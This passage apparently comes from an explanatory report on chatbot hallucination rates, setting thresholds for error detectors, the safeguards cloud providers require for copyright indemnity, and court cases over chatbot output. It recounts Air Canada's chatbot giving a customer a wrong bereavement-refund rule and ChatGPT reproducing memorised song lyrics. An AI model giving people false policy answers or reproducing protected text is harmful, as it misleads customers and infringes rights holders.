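*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) also found from archived copies that the figure went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day of publication. OpenAI told the reporter that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is large relative to a result of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the model's technical documentation doesn't give the number of test items.

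OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, on October 26, 2026. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that its factual error rate on OpenAI's own tests was 16.7% at low reasoning effort, down from 53.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also advertises "a significant step up on factuality". Blake calls 16.7% the minimum that companies should expect in production, but the test result doesn't establish that. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged. If the 16.7% comes from those cases, the rate on ordinary questions should be lower, because the tested questions had already caused trouble.

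An older OpenAI test on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, run with web browsing on, shows that the error rate depends on whether one counts claims or responses. In that test, 9.6% of the claims made by the main version of GPT-5 were incorrect, and 11.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the version that reasons before answering, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. For GPT-4o, the older model, they were 12.9% and 20.6%.

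Models that decline to answer more often make fewer errors, but the answers they do give may still often be wrong. On a set of hard factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that a small GPT-5 model declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and was wrong 75%. Of the questions each model answered, the GPT-5 model got 54% wrong and o4-mini got 76% wrong.

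Vectara's leaderboard measures whether a source document supports a model's answer, which none of these figures does. Its October 2026 rates of unsupported answers for four leading developers' models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. A detector with 80% recall would miss 13 bad answers in every 1,000 answers at the lowest rate and 38 at the highest. Moving to a model that fabricates less can therefore reduce the remaining risk as much as a much better detector would, if the new model's errors aren't harder to catch.

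### Setting a threshold on one's own traffic

A company can find its own rates of false flags and missed errors by drawing a random sample of real answers and having staff label them without seeing the detector's scores. The sample has to include answers the detector passed, because labelling only the flagged ones shows how many flags were right but not how many errors were missed. Planting errors is cheaper, but planted errors are often easier to catch than natural ones.

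The next step is to try several thresholds and compare their costs. Suppose an employee's review of a flagged answer costs €2 and always gives the right result. For a sample of 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, three thresholds might compare like this:

| Threshold | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Total cost if a miss costs €50 | Total cost if a miss costs €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 5 | 400 | €1,240 | €1,040 |
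| Middle | 20 | 90 | €1,340 | €540 |
| Flags rarely | 40 | 20 | €2,160 | €560 |

If a miss costs €50, it pays to review nearly half of all answers, while at €10 the middle threshold is best. An answer is worth reviewing if its chance of being bad exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. With a review cost of €2, that cutoff is 4% for a €50 miss and 20% for a €10 miss. Conformal calibration can instead set a target miss rate in advance, but it doesn't limit the number of false alarms.

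The company needs to test the threshold on answers it did not use to choose it. Otherwise, the threshold may suit the original sample only by chance. Răduță and colleagues set their threshold on one part of RAGTruth and tested it on another.

The number of known errors limits how precise the result can be. For an expected miss rate m and a margin of w either way, the number needed for 95% confidence is about

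n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / w²

If a detector's miss rate is around 20%, testing it on some 60 known errors gives a margin of error of ten percentage points, and testing it on about 250 gives five. Very low miss rates need a different rule: if the detector misses none of n errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A detector that catches all of 60 errors therefore probably has a miss rate below 5%, but showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 errors without a miss. If the chatbot gets one answer in twenty wrong, finding 300 errors means labelling about 6,000 answers.

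These results hold only for the chatbot and detector that produced them. A new chatbot model may make fewer but subtler errors, which detectors miss more often. Updating the model behind the detector can also shift the detector's scores, even if the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch.

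Răduță and colleagues describe a sensible routine for any such change. The company first runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled cases, and goes ahead only if the new one does better in a case-by-case statistical comparison. It then sends a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, to the new version and switches back if quality drops.

Their example uses a fixed set of 50 cases, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small one. If a new version corrected ten cases and broke two, the improvement would be just statistically significant at the 5% level on the usual test, but if it corrected six and broke one, it would not be. Fifty cases also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Four bad answers out of 50 is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

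### What Microsoft's copyright promise requires

For copied material, a contract can cover some of the remaining risk. Microsoft promises to defend customers of its Azure OpenAI service if someone sues them for copyright infringement over the service's output, and to pay any resulting judgment. The promise holds only if the customer has put certain safeguards in place, which Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out:

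| Use | Copy check | If the check flags output after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | Must block matches | Not covered |
| Generating code | May block or label matches; with labels, the customer must follow any cited licence | Covered only if the customer follows the cited licence |
| GitHub products | Must be set to "Block", or the customer must follow cited licences | No separate rule |

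For text and code on Azure OpenAI, the customer must also keep the jailbreak filter in blocking mode and use a system prompt that tells the model to avoid infringing copyright. The customer must test its application for copied content, deal with any significant copying it finds, and keep a report to show Microsoft if a claim arrives. Customers usually have six months to adopt a new requirement. Microsoft's Copilots with fixed safety settings are exempt from these rules.

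These conditions limit how a company can respond to a flag and still keep the protection. A publisher loses it by only labeling matching text and letting editors decide what to do. A company also loses it if it shows text as the model writes it, before the filter has checked it, and the filter later flags the passage at issue. Agents need particular care because they have separate filter settings, which can leave a required check switched off.

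Microsoft's promise to defend customers doesn't depend on whether the filter caught the copy. Its text check doesn't list books among its categories, but a customer that met all the conditions could still ask for a defense against a claim over a passage from a novel. The promise covers only intellectual property, so if a chatbot invents a refund policy, Microsoft's customer bears the loss. None of the required safeguards is a groundedness check.

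Amazon and Google made similar promises in their 2025 terms, each covering the output of listed services. AWS listed only its own AI services, so a customer using another developer's model through Bedrock had to check that developer's terms for coverage. Both companies excluded customers who bypassed the available filters or knew that the output was likely to infringe. Neither set requirements as specific as Microsoft's table of filters and modes, so a customer is less certain in advance whether its settings qualify.

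### What courts have made of filters and chatbots

A filter can also become a legal obligation. Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, and in January 2025 a federal judge in California approved a partial agreement. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate failures the publishers reported. The agreement set no maximum miss rate. It also did not settle whether Anthropic could lawfully train on the lyrics, so the lawsuit continued.

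In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court went further in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held that OpenAI, not the users who wrote the prompts, was responsible for that output, and that memorisation of the lyrics in the model was itself copying. An output filter can't prevent that second infringement, because the copy exists in the model whether or not anyone sees it. The judgment was open to appeal when issued, and it concerned the model's developer, not a business that rents a model.

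In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a British Columbia small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over its chatbot's answer to a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

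The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't identify the kind of software the chatbot used. But a groundedness check is built to catch this kind of error, since the answer contradicted a page the airline already had. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule. The tribunal rejected this because customers have no reason to think that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. So a company that shows a flagged answer with a citation may still have to pay if the answer is wrong.
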